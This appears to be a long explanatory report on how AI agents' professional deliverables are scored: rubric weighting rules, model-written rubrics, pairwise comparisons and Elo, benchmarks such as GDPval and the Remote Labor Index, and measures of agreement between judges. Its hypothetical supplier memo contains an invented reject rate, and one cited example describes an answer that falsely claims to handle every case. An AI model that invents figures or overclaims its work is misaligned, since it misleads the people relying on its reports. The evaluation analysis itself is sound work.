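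The advantage of the first formula is that scores don't depend on whether a criterion is phrased positively or negatively. "Contains an invented figure" with a weight of −5 is equivalent to "contains no invented figure" with a weight of 5. The disadvantage is that an agent gets credit for doing nothing. A blank page contains no invented figures and is within the two-page limit, so it scores 7/19, or 0.37.

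Other rules change the result much more:

| Scoring rule | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Count positive criteria only | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Subtract penalties, divide by positive weights | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Give credit for penalties avoided | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Same, but zero for any invented figure | 0.79 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

The judge gave each memo the same marks in every row. The rules reflect different assumptions about how much harm an invented figure does, and those assumptions are judgements about quality. Setting the weights involves the same kind of judgement. If the penalty were 3 instead of 5, Memo B would beat Memo A by 0.82 to 0.76 under the third rule. The number of criteria matters too, since three 2-point criteria about layout would together outweigh the total cost.

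Some evidence suggests that adding up points can hide a fundamental error, which supports a rule that gives zero for certain errors. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for the country's public procurement appeals board. An AI judge, given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance and attaching a deduction or a lower grade to them, but notes that nobody has tested whether this would have caught the three judgments. A zero-score rule also needs careful wording, because "any invented figure" would penalise a made-up page count as heavily as a made-up price.

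Under all-or-nothing scoring, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 20 in only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of attempts. That rises to 36% at 95% per criterion and 82% at 99%, so a modest improvement on each criterion can look like a large gain in ability. In practice, criteria are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one contract may fail three criteria at once. When failures cluster in the same attempts like this, more of the other attempts are perfect than this calculation suggests.

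Open-ended work is also hard to score because good memos can take different routes. A criterion such as "recommends Supplier B" would fail a well-argued memo for Supplier A and reward a lucky guess. Nagl would give credit for the argument, not the result. But one route may still offer more points than another. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for a reasoned choice and 6 for designing a late-delivery penalty, which only a memo recommending Supplier A needs. A sound memo for Supplier B can then earn at most 4 points out of 10. If the judge scores it out of 4 instead, it gets full marks for less work. Nagl discusses a law exam with the same structure and concludes that no formula settles how to score it. The examiner has to decide what counts as an equal performance on each route.

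### Criteria written by models

Rubrics like these take a lot of human work. Sharma and colleagues' 101 questions and rubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. A model can draft a rubric in seconds, so it matters how much worse its draft is than one written by people.

Wang and colleagues cite a 27% gap between rubrics written by models and by experts. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often AI judges picked the same answer as people in 1,147 pairs where people had already chosen the better one. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human choice 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it had written itself and 84.9% with a human-written rubric. The gap is the difference in judging accuracy between the last two, 27.1 percentage points. Across the seven models compared, it ranged from about 22 to 28 points.

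Five methods of generating rubrics with models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The 27% figure is not the share of human criteria that model-written rubrics omit, which was considerably higher.

However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains how a judge without a rubric could do worse than chance. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. The tasks were also mainly chat, coding and science questions, and few resembled a supplier review.

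In one example, a user asked for code to convert database queries between systems "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and say which cases it would cover. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries and a complete solution, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with a made-up rate. In both cases the model's rubric accepted the request as written. A rubric for the supplier memo could have the same flaw if its author never considered that keeping two suppliers might be better than keeping one.

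More elaborate methods have helped only a little. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model draft five rubrics and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The drafting model then looked for missing criteria, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric failed to catch, and removed criteria that the weak model met clearly more often than the strong one. Among the RubricBench pairs with clearly different scores, the resulting rubrics favoured the better answer 59.8% of the time. The team also ranked eight models' answers to PRBench questions with the generated rubric and again with the expert one. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.516, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Rubricon* recommends that experts review every generated rubric.

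The method assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, so it would wrongly delete a criterion that penalises a fault more common in strong models, such as a made-up claim subtle enough to be convincing.

Expert rubrics have flaws too, though. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry tasks from one benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the human-written example answers in the health conversation benchmark HealthBench did not score highly on its physician-written rubrics. Part of the disagreement between models and experts may therefore come from the experts. The models that wrote the rubrics in both studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

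Models seem to write better criteria when they start from something experts have made. For FinProBench, a benchmark of financial work, Wang and colleagues had models read 1,723 real documents from 57 occupations, at least 20 from each, and keep the features that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents. The models turned these features into criteria and added others specific to the task. The 20 finished rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria each, typically including three penalties.

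To test the method, the team extracted standards from documents the models had not used and checked how many the criteria covered. For occupations whose documents are common online, such as equity research, criteria written from the task prompt alone covered 89.2% of the standards, and criteria based on real documents covered 90.7%. For 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. Real documents therefore helped more where the model was unlikely to have already learned the conventions.

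This is good evidence that the method finds what professionals usually do. But no independent practitioners checked the criteria, so some may reflect habit more than quality. A standard disclaimer passes a 60% threshold, but the unusual analysis that makes one report outstanding does not. The professionals' own documents averaged only 73.7 out of 100 on rubrics the models derived from other documents of the same type.

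### What a list leaves out

Some people doubt that any list of criteria can capture quality. Nagl takes the objection seriously and cites a 2009 paper by the education researcher D. Royce Sadler on the limits of criteria fixed in advance. In law, such criteria may fail to capture qualities such as persuasiveness and the weighing of arguments.

For example, the head of purchasing might prefer one supplier memo because it spends most of its space on the fact that decides the matter and covers the rest briefly. Adding the criterion "gives most space to the decisive issue" would still leave the judge to work out which issue is decisive, and that takes the expert judgement the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

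Lists of criteria also tend to reward coverage. A memo that mentions everything will meet more criteria than one that leaves out what the reader doesn't need, and a penalty for irrelevance works only if the rubric's author foresaw the irrelevant material. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports scored somewhat higher for two of their three agents (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28), though they couldn't tell how much of this came from useful content. Some direct evidence for the objection comes from *JudgmentBench*, where practising attorneys ranked answers much closer to the intended order of quality when they compared them in pairs than when they scored them with rubrics.

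Nagl nevertheless defends rubrics as the default when someone may have to justify a score. If Memo A gets 0.79, its author can see that the missing points were for the renewal clause, open the contract and object if the clause isn't there. If the criterion is wrong, the company can correct it and rescore every memo. An expert who writes "79" gives the author nothing so specific to dispute. The company can also reuse the rubric for every agent that attempts the task, and parts of it for other tasks. Wang and colleagues took about 65% of each rubric from criteria shared across an occupation, and estimate that this cut the work per task from about four hours to 35 minutes.

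These are strong practical reasons, but they don't answer the objection, because a company can audit a rubric thoroughly and reuse it for years even if it omits what experts care about most. Nagl suggests reserving a limited share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for overall qualities such as how well the answer weighs the issues, provided the grader gives a written reason. That seems sensible for the supplier memo, although Nagl says such hybrids still need testing.

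### Fixed principles, checks fitted to the report

Another weakness of a rubric written in advance is that its author can't know what a particular memo will claim. The memo rubric's author could penalise invented figures in general but could not have written a check for Memo B's 0.4%. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *JADE*, a system for scoring professional reports, by combining criteria that experts fix beforehand with checks that a model writes for each report.

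Experts first write a set of reusable evaluation principles, each with its own checkpoints, for matters such as regulatory compliance. They wrote 17 principles for supplier research. Labels on each request determine which principles apply, five on average, and a model turns those principles into a checklist for that request. The same principles always apply to a given request, whichever agent answers it.

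The model then reads the report and writes a second checklist for it. Some items cover the truth of factual claims, which a separate agent checks by searching the web. Others cover whether conclusions have enough support. A conclusion earns no points if it depends on a claim that fails the check, however well argued it is. The final score is the score for reasoning multiplied by the average reliability of the factual claims.

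Memo B, for example, earned 3 points under the ordinary rubric because its recommendation followed from its figures, even though the decisive figure was invented. Suppose the checking agent searches the 40 files instead of the web, and this check replaces the penalty. Memo B loses those 3 points and keeps 11 of 14. If the invented rate is one of eight factual claims and the other seven are true, its score is 11/14 × 7/8, or 0.69. Memo A, with no false claims, gets 10/14, or 0.71.

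Lin and colleagues tested the system on real requests from business buyers, such as one for certified suppliers of steel tumblers with cheap shipping to the United States. Five experts scored 180 reports. The correlation with their scores was 0.667 when an AI judge gave only an overall mark, 0.769 when it used a generated checklist, 0.844 when the expert principles guided the checklist, and 0.858 with the full system, which added checks fitted to each report. Just over half of the gain therefore came from using a checklist, and most of the rest came from the fixed principles. The added checks improved the correlation only slightly, but they may still be useful, since a single false claim can matter a great deal to a buyer without changing the average much.

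The experts spent less than 15 person-days on the principles, which applied to all 150 requests in the benchmark. By comparison, 262 physicians worked for 11 months on the rubrics for HealthBench. Running the system costs about 13 cents per report, compared with roughly one cent or less for the simple judge.

Broad principles work less well where quality depends on particular facts. On difficult HealthBench tasks, the system's scores correlated at only 0.228 with scores from the physicians' checklists, which include details such as exact drug doses. In that test, a model wrote the principles by summarising the physicians' criteria, so principles written by physicians might have done better.

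Whether to refuse credit for a conclusion that rests on a false claim also depends on what the score is for. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids examiners from penalising an error again in later steps that are wrong only because of it. An exam is supposed to measure the candidate's skill, and a candidate who reasons well from a mistaken premise has still shown skill. The head of purchasing can't act on a recommendation that rests on an invented reject rate, but a developer testing whether the agent can reason from figures to a recommendation might reasonably give Memo B its 3 points back.

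## Comparing an agent's deliverable with a professional's

A company can also judge a supplier memo without writing any criteria. The head of purchasing takes the agent's memo and one her analyst wrote from the same 40 files, removes the names, and asks an experienced buyer which he would rather have received. This is a pairwise comparison. The analyst's memo is the reference deliverable, a professional's work on the same task that serves as the standard.

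Comparing two deliverables removes the disagreement that arises because some judges score more strictly than others. Suppose a strict buyer gives the agent's memo 62 and the analyst's 70, while a lenient buyer gives them 81 and 88. The two buyers' scores are almost 20 points apart, but both would choose the analyst's memo. *JudgmentBench* traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they score one thing alone. Later researchers found that comparisons take raters less mental effort and can make marking complex work, such as essays, more reliable.

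In Thurstone's statistical model of these choices, the same memo strikes a judge as slightly better on one occasion and slightly worse on another. This variation often reverses the choice between two memos of similar quality, but rarely between two of very different quality. The share of judges who prefer one memo therefore shows roughly how far apart the two are in quality.

### From choices to a scale

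The usual way to turn many such choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent (or each deliverable) a strength θ, and the chance that agent i beats agent j is

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

An analyst collects the judges' choices and looks for the strengths that make those choices most probable. Elo scores, which come from chess, use the same formula with a different unit. If one agent leads another by d points, its chance of winning is

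P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the leading agent should win about 64% of comparisons. The lead can also be calculated from the win rate. If one agent's memos win 64 out of 100 comparisons, the odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives 100 points. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% win rate, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

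A model can rank first with only a modest lead. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports results from AA-3D, a test in which human graders rate interactive 3D experiences built by models. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with 1318 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1271. If the scores follow the usual Elo convention, this 47-point lead means that graders would prefer GPT-6.2 Astra's work to Claude Fable 5.2's about 57% of the time.

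Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score would change none of them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore needed a fixed point for the Remote Labor Index, and set the human professionals' score at 1,000.

The formula also assumes that all the agents can be ranked on a single scale. If agent X leads Y by 100 points and Y leads Z by 100, then X should beat Z 76% of the time. But it may not if judges prefer X to Y for its accuracy, Y to Z for its clarity and Z to X for its layout. Even when preferences aren't circular, the formula can fit poorly. In the first results on the Remote Labor Index, the best agent had an Elo score of 509, which implies a 5.6% chance of winning against the professionals' 1,000. Evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. Most readers of the benchmark care about this second rate,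 and the Elo scores imply one more than twice as high.

### Experts comparing unlabelled work

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, is probably the best-known use of this method on office work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations, and published 220 of them. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz.

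Other experts from the same occupation graded the deliverables for the 220 public tasks. Each expert read the request and its files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

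The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, a flaw few professionals would have left in work for a client. Graders who recognise a machine's work might mark it down because they distrust it, or mark it up because it is better than they expected. Nobody measured whether either happened.

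In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported that the new model outperformed professionals on the benchmark's well-specified tasks. The technology site Aigazine gives win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.

Ties make these percentages easy to misread. If an agent wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, it and the professional both have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. An agent can even score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. The research group Epoch AI shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. The choice matters little for GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 70.9%. Professionals won the other 29.1% of comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost unless ties made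 up at least 41.8% of the total.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra in November, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 5.3 points on GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer models do better on OpenAI's test, but we can't tell from these gains how close either model is to a professional without knowing the scores they started from.

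It is also hard to tell what the graders were rewarding. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that in the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. Good formatting may have won many of those comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled at layout while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. But they warn that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which could also explain some of the gap.

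In a small experiment with GPT-5, the researchers added a general prompt that told the model to check its work for correctness, look at its files as images and avoid excess verbosity. The black squares disappeared, and graders preferred the model's work five percentage points more often. Some of that gain may reflect more accurate work, and a client would be right to prefer a file without black squares. Still, a company that reads only the win rate can't tell whether a new model is better at analysis or better at checking how its files look.

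### Whether a client would accept it

The head of purchasing may only need to know whether she could use the agent's memo in place of the analyst's, even if she would slightly prefer the analyst's. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring this than a test of which memo is better.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So they had evaluators read the brief, open the agent's files and the freelancer's files, and choose one of three verdicts:

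1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's or is of significantly lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the freelancer's work.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. The imagined client is meant to keep evaluators' personal tastes from affecting the result.

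This standard can give a different result from a plain preference. Suppose the analyst's memo includes a price forecast that nobody asked for and the agent's memo doesn't. A grader choosing between them might pick the analyst's memo for the forecast, while an evaluator on the index could still accept the agent's. However, none of the three verdict descriptions quite fits a memo that meets the brief a little less well than the analyst's but is still good enough for a reasonable client. Evaluators then have to decide whether the analyst's memo or the client's needs should set the standard.

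When few deliverables are acceptable, the automation rate also doesn't show whether the unacceptable ones are improving. Mazeika and colleagues therefore compared agents with each other separately, with the freelancer's work available as a reference. Evaluators judged which of two deliverables was closer to being acceptable and which was better overall. The overall judgement counted only if both deliverables were acceptable; otherwise, the judgement about acceptability did. In the 2025 results, ChatGPT agent scored 13 Elo points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, although evaluators accepted 1.3% of its work and 2.1% of Claude's.

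The highest automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. The earlier figure corresponds to 35 accepted projects and the full result to 38, so evaluators accepted three of the remaining 22.

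Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% in November was about twice the next best result. Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Of the 240 projects, Opus 5.5 is one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 is 48 ahead of Opus 5.5, far more than chance would explain.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from changes to the setup around the models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 4.17% in an earlier setup, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new one. Without a test of the older model in the newer setup, we can't tell how much each change contributed. The July models also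 had different budgets. Fable 5 had $150 per project and the others had $50, because its tokens cost more. These differences matter a lot to a researcher measuring how fast models are improving, but they may not matter to a company deciding whether to use agents, since it would buy the model and the setup together.

In the July results, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken a professional longer. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

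The standard also works only if evaluators examine more than the most visible file. One project asked for images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator who compared only the pictures could have accepted the work.

### Comparisons and rubrics on the same legal work

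*JudgmentBench* tested whether comparisons or rubrics are better for recognising quality. Its 30 tasks come from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and include drafting contract clauses, analysing court filings and advising on mergers. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part.

The researchers needed drafts whose order of quality they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by changing only the part of the prompt that set the level for six qualities together: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 drafts at each level of each task, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single unusually good or bad one.

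Each lawyer alternated between the methods from task to task, so none used both on the same task. On one task they scored three drafts, one from each level, with the rubric that legal experts had written for it. On the next they compared three drafts in pairs and had to choose a winner every time, even if the choice felt arbitrary. The researchers then pooled the judgements on each task, averaging the rubric scores and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the comparisons, and checked whether each method had put the three levels in the intended order.

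A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly right, 0.5 means two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 means the order is reversed. Random guessing averages 0. Across the 30 tasks, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparisons placed the "excellent" drafts above the "intermediate" ones on 97% of tasks, while rubrics did so on 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

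Comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.74 for a rubric score. Three drafts require three comparisons or three rubric scores, so these times can be compared directly. The advantage shrinks as the number of drafts grows. Ten drafts form 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare at that speed, while ten rubric scores would take about 47. An evaluator can skip many of the pairs, but each draft's ranking is then based on less evidence.

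The 0.908 comes from pooling the choices of about 17 lawyers for each task and method, which removed much of the noise. Smaller groups scored lower. With comparisons, lawyers with 12 to 15 years' experience averaged 0.549, and those with 20 years or more averaged 0.224. Rubrics scored lower still in both groups, so the methods ranked in the same order. But a firm that asks one partner to compare two drafts shouldn't expect a result close to 0.908.

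The harder problem is that the rubrics may not have been suited to detecting these differences. Harvey's experts wrote them to award points for structure, style and substance and to deduct points for invented or irrelevant material, not to measure the six qualities in the prompt. Some rubrics have only two or three criteria. The model also worked from the same passages of the source documents at every level. If an "intermediate" draft and an "excellent" draft both identified the clause that triggers a payment, they should earn equal marks on a criterion about that clause. The excellent draft might discuss the consequences more fully, but it would earn more marks for this only if the rubric's author had included a criterion for it.

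*JudgmentBench* considers a related explanation, that the rubrics were too easy and gave nearly every draft a high score, but rejects it because scores were spread across the whole range. The spread is good evidence that the rubrics weren't too easy. It doesn't show that the differences in scores were related to the six qualities, since drafts at the same level also differed from one another and lawyers can apply criteria differently.

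The researchers' evidence that the levels differed is also somewhat circular. They asked GPT-5.4 to compare drafts in pairs, and it preferred "excellent" to "good" 69 times out of 100 and "good" to "intermediate" 67 times. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had also reviewed the approach as a whole. Both checks relied on overall impressions, and nobody confirmed the levels by counting the kinds of errors that rubrics are good at finding. The levels may still be valid, but checking them this way favours comparisons over rubrics in the test that followed.

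The researchers acknowledge two other difficulties. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real draft may be thorough but unclear. Rubrics might do better with such drafts because they score strengths and weaknesses separately. The prompt may also have left stylistic signs of each level that a reader could notice without following the legal argument. The median comparison took under two minutes, which makes this more plausible, though lawyers would have gone faster after the first pair because they had already read some of the drafts.

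A fairer test would plant specific faults in otherwise strong drafts. One version of the supplier memo could be elegant but give the wrong termination fee, and another could be plain but correct. Judges would then rank the versions twice, once with a rubric and once by comparing them directly. With a rubric that included a criterion about the fee, they would probably rank the correct memo higher, but with direct comparison they would probably do so only if they opened the contracts.

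*JudgmentBench* shows that an expert-written rubric can miss differences that a group of practising lawyers notices consistently. This is an important warning for anyone who treats a total rubric score as a summary of quality, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's advice to use comparisons by default in legal evaluation.

The two methods also give different results for work whose quality nobody set in advance. In Anthropic's table for the office benchmark AA-Briefcase v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score almost the same on the rubric (61.8% and 61.2%), but their Elo scores are 1611 and 1800. That gap implies Opus 5.5 would win about 75% of direct comparisons. Opus 5.5 is also slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Elo, 1800 to 1785, although Fable 5.2 leads by almost five points on the rubric. The work that wins comparisons may be better in ways the rubric omits, or it may only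 look better, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What a preference leaves out

If the buyer prefers the analyst's memo, the agent's developer learns only that the agent lost. A rubric would at least show that it missed the renewal clause. Evaluators can also ask judges for their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues did this and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. These explanations are useful to developers, but collecting and sorting them takes extra work, and they may leave out some of what influenced the judge's choice.

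Like a total score, a win rate doesn't separate serious faults from minor ones. Suppose two agents each write 100 memos, and a buyer compares each memo with the analyst's. Agent P loses 40 comparisons, all because its prose is clumsy. Agent Q loses 35, but ten of those memos recommend a supplier on the basis of a wrong termination fee. Agent Q has the higher win rate, yet the company might sensibly choose Agent P, whose faults an editor can fix. Winning memos can contain serious errors too, since a memo with a wrong fee can still win if the analyst's memo is worse or the buyer doesn't check the fee.

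*JudgmentBench* suggests using a rubric to support a comparison instead of to assign scores. The buyer could first check the termination fee, the notice date and the total costs in both memos, and then decide which memo is better overall. The buyer would still be judging each memo as a whole, but would be less likely to overlook a wrong figure because the memo sounds confident.

Neither a preference nor an Elo score can show that the better memo is good enough. If both memos overlook the June deadline for ending Supplier A's contract, one will still win unless the buyer calls a tie. A professional's memo is a more demanding comparison than another agent's, but professionals overlook deadlines too. The head of purchasing could include a memo she considers barely acceptable among those her buyers compare. If an agent's memos nearly always beat that one, its work is probably usable on average,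 but somebody still has to look up the notice date before she releases any particular memo.

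## How far expert judges agree

Rubrics and comparisons both rely on judgement, and competent judges might disagree. If one buyer passes the agent's supplier memo and another fails it, the company has learned little about the memo. It needs to know how often its judges agree, and how much of that agreement is due to chance.

### Agreement by luck

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of deliverables on which two judges give the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is rare. If two judges each pass 5% of a large pile of memos at random, without reading any, they both pass 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and both fail 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. They agree on 90.5% of the memos.

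The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, explains that kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. The two random judges have a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 95% of memos at the same pass rates, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47.

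Kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is much more common than the others. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated AI benchmarks, three annotators gave each question one of two labels. In one language, all three agreed on 84% of the questions, and pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time. But the version of kappa for several judges was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. AC1, an alternative measure that is more stable when one label is rare, was 0.88.

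AC1 can also be misleading when passes are rare. For yes-or-no verdicts, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of passes, so a low pass rate makes the estimate small. The two judges who gave random verdicts without reading the memos would get an AC1 of about 0.9. A simpler check is the share of memos passed by one judge that the other also passed, which is 5% for these two judges.

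### Four figures that count different things

Benchmarks of professional work report agreement between human judges ranging from 71% to 94%. Two of these figures measure agreement on single yes-or-no criteria. For PRBench, the finance and law benchmark, two experts marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion on 101 tasks. They agreed 79.6% of the time, according to Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, and Akyürek and colleagues report a kappa of 0.589. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks that each pair a research report or a coding agent's log with one criterion. Two groups of annotators labelled every pair separately.

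| Benchmark | Reported agreement | What the judges decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 70.8% | Which deliverable is better, with half credit if only one judge calls a tie | Not reported |
| PRBench | 79.6% | Whether an answer meets one criterion | 0.589 |
| RuVerBench | 90.4% | Whether an output meets one criterion, with unclear criteria removed | 0.808 |
| Remote Labor Index | 94.4% | Whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's | Not reported |

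The agreement rates do not show that freelance projects are easier to judge than legal answers. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the professional's. They calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, averaged over all pairs. The share of identical verdicts could be anywhere from 42%, if every disagreement involved a tie, to 71%, if none did.

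GDPval considered kappa "less directly applicable" because the values are ordered. But James describes a weighted kappa for this kind of scale, which gives partial credit for near agreement. Two experts who picked verdicts at random from the same distribution would score at least 50% on GDPval's measure, so its weighted kappa could be at most about 0.42.

Measured agreement can rise a great deal when near misses count as agreement. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), practitioners rated how strongly working practices affect software quality. Pairs of practitioners gave identical ratings 73.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.4. When ratings one level apart also counted as agreement, the rate rose to 86.4% and kappa to 0.69.

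How often judges agree also depends on how many answers they can choose from. On the Lithuanian questions in *Gold vs. Translation*, all three annotators agreed 80% of the time on the label with two options, but only 36% of the time on a label with four.

PRBench and RuVerBench are easier to compare because both ask yes-or-no questions and both have kappas that imply chance agreement of about 50%. The gap in agreement between them therefore isn't due to one verdict being rare. Part of the gap exists because Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. But even if the annotators had disagreed on all of these, agreement would still have been about 85%. The rest probably comes from how the annotators were selected and trained, and from differences in the work being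 judged.

The 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index is the hardest figure to interpret, because almost all the work failed and Mazeika and colleagues give no chance-corrected version. By majority verdict, the six agents in their main results passed on 0.8% to 2.5% of projects. Kappa, however, depends on how often individual evaluators voted to pass, which the paper doesn't report. If the 94.4% refers to pairs of evaluators, kappa would be 0.41 if each evaluator passed 5% of the work, but only 0.04 if each passed 3%.

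The researchers' own checks give some further support to the verdicts. They checked every pass and reviewed a random sample of 50 projects for acceptable work that evaluators had wrongly failed. They found none, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That limit is more than twice the best agent's automation rate, so the sample was too small to rule out that evaluators had missed as much acceptable work as they found.

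Agreement was much lower when evaluators on the index compared two agents' deliverables. Given three possible verdicts, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, for a kappa of about 0.36. They held opposite preferences only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. If both figures refer to pairs of evaluators, GDPval's formula would give about 75% agreement, higher than GDPval's own result.

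Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often on the pass-or-fail verdict as agents improved. In July 2026, Scale Labs still listed the 2025 agreement figure of 94.4% on the benchmark's leaderboard. The Center for AI Safety reported that month that the best agent had an automation rate of 15.8%, and the best rate has since reached 41.3%. Two evaluators who each passed that share of projects at random would agree only 52% of the time, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to how well evaluators agree now.

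### Professionals judging ordinary work

Professionals also disagree about work that has nothing to do with AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested this while consulting for a large insurance company. In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), he says that about 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, each priced the same realistic case, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. The measure of disagreement was the difference between two underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. Kahneman recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that the company's executives expected about 10%.

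*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. At 55%, one underwriter might ask for $14,500 and another for $25,500, where the executives would have expected something like $19,000 and $21,000. According to *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business review of the book, 828 senior executives from various industries also gave a median guess of 10% for how much expert judgements vary.

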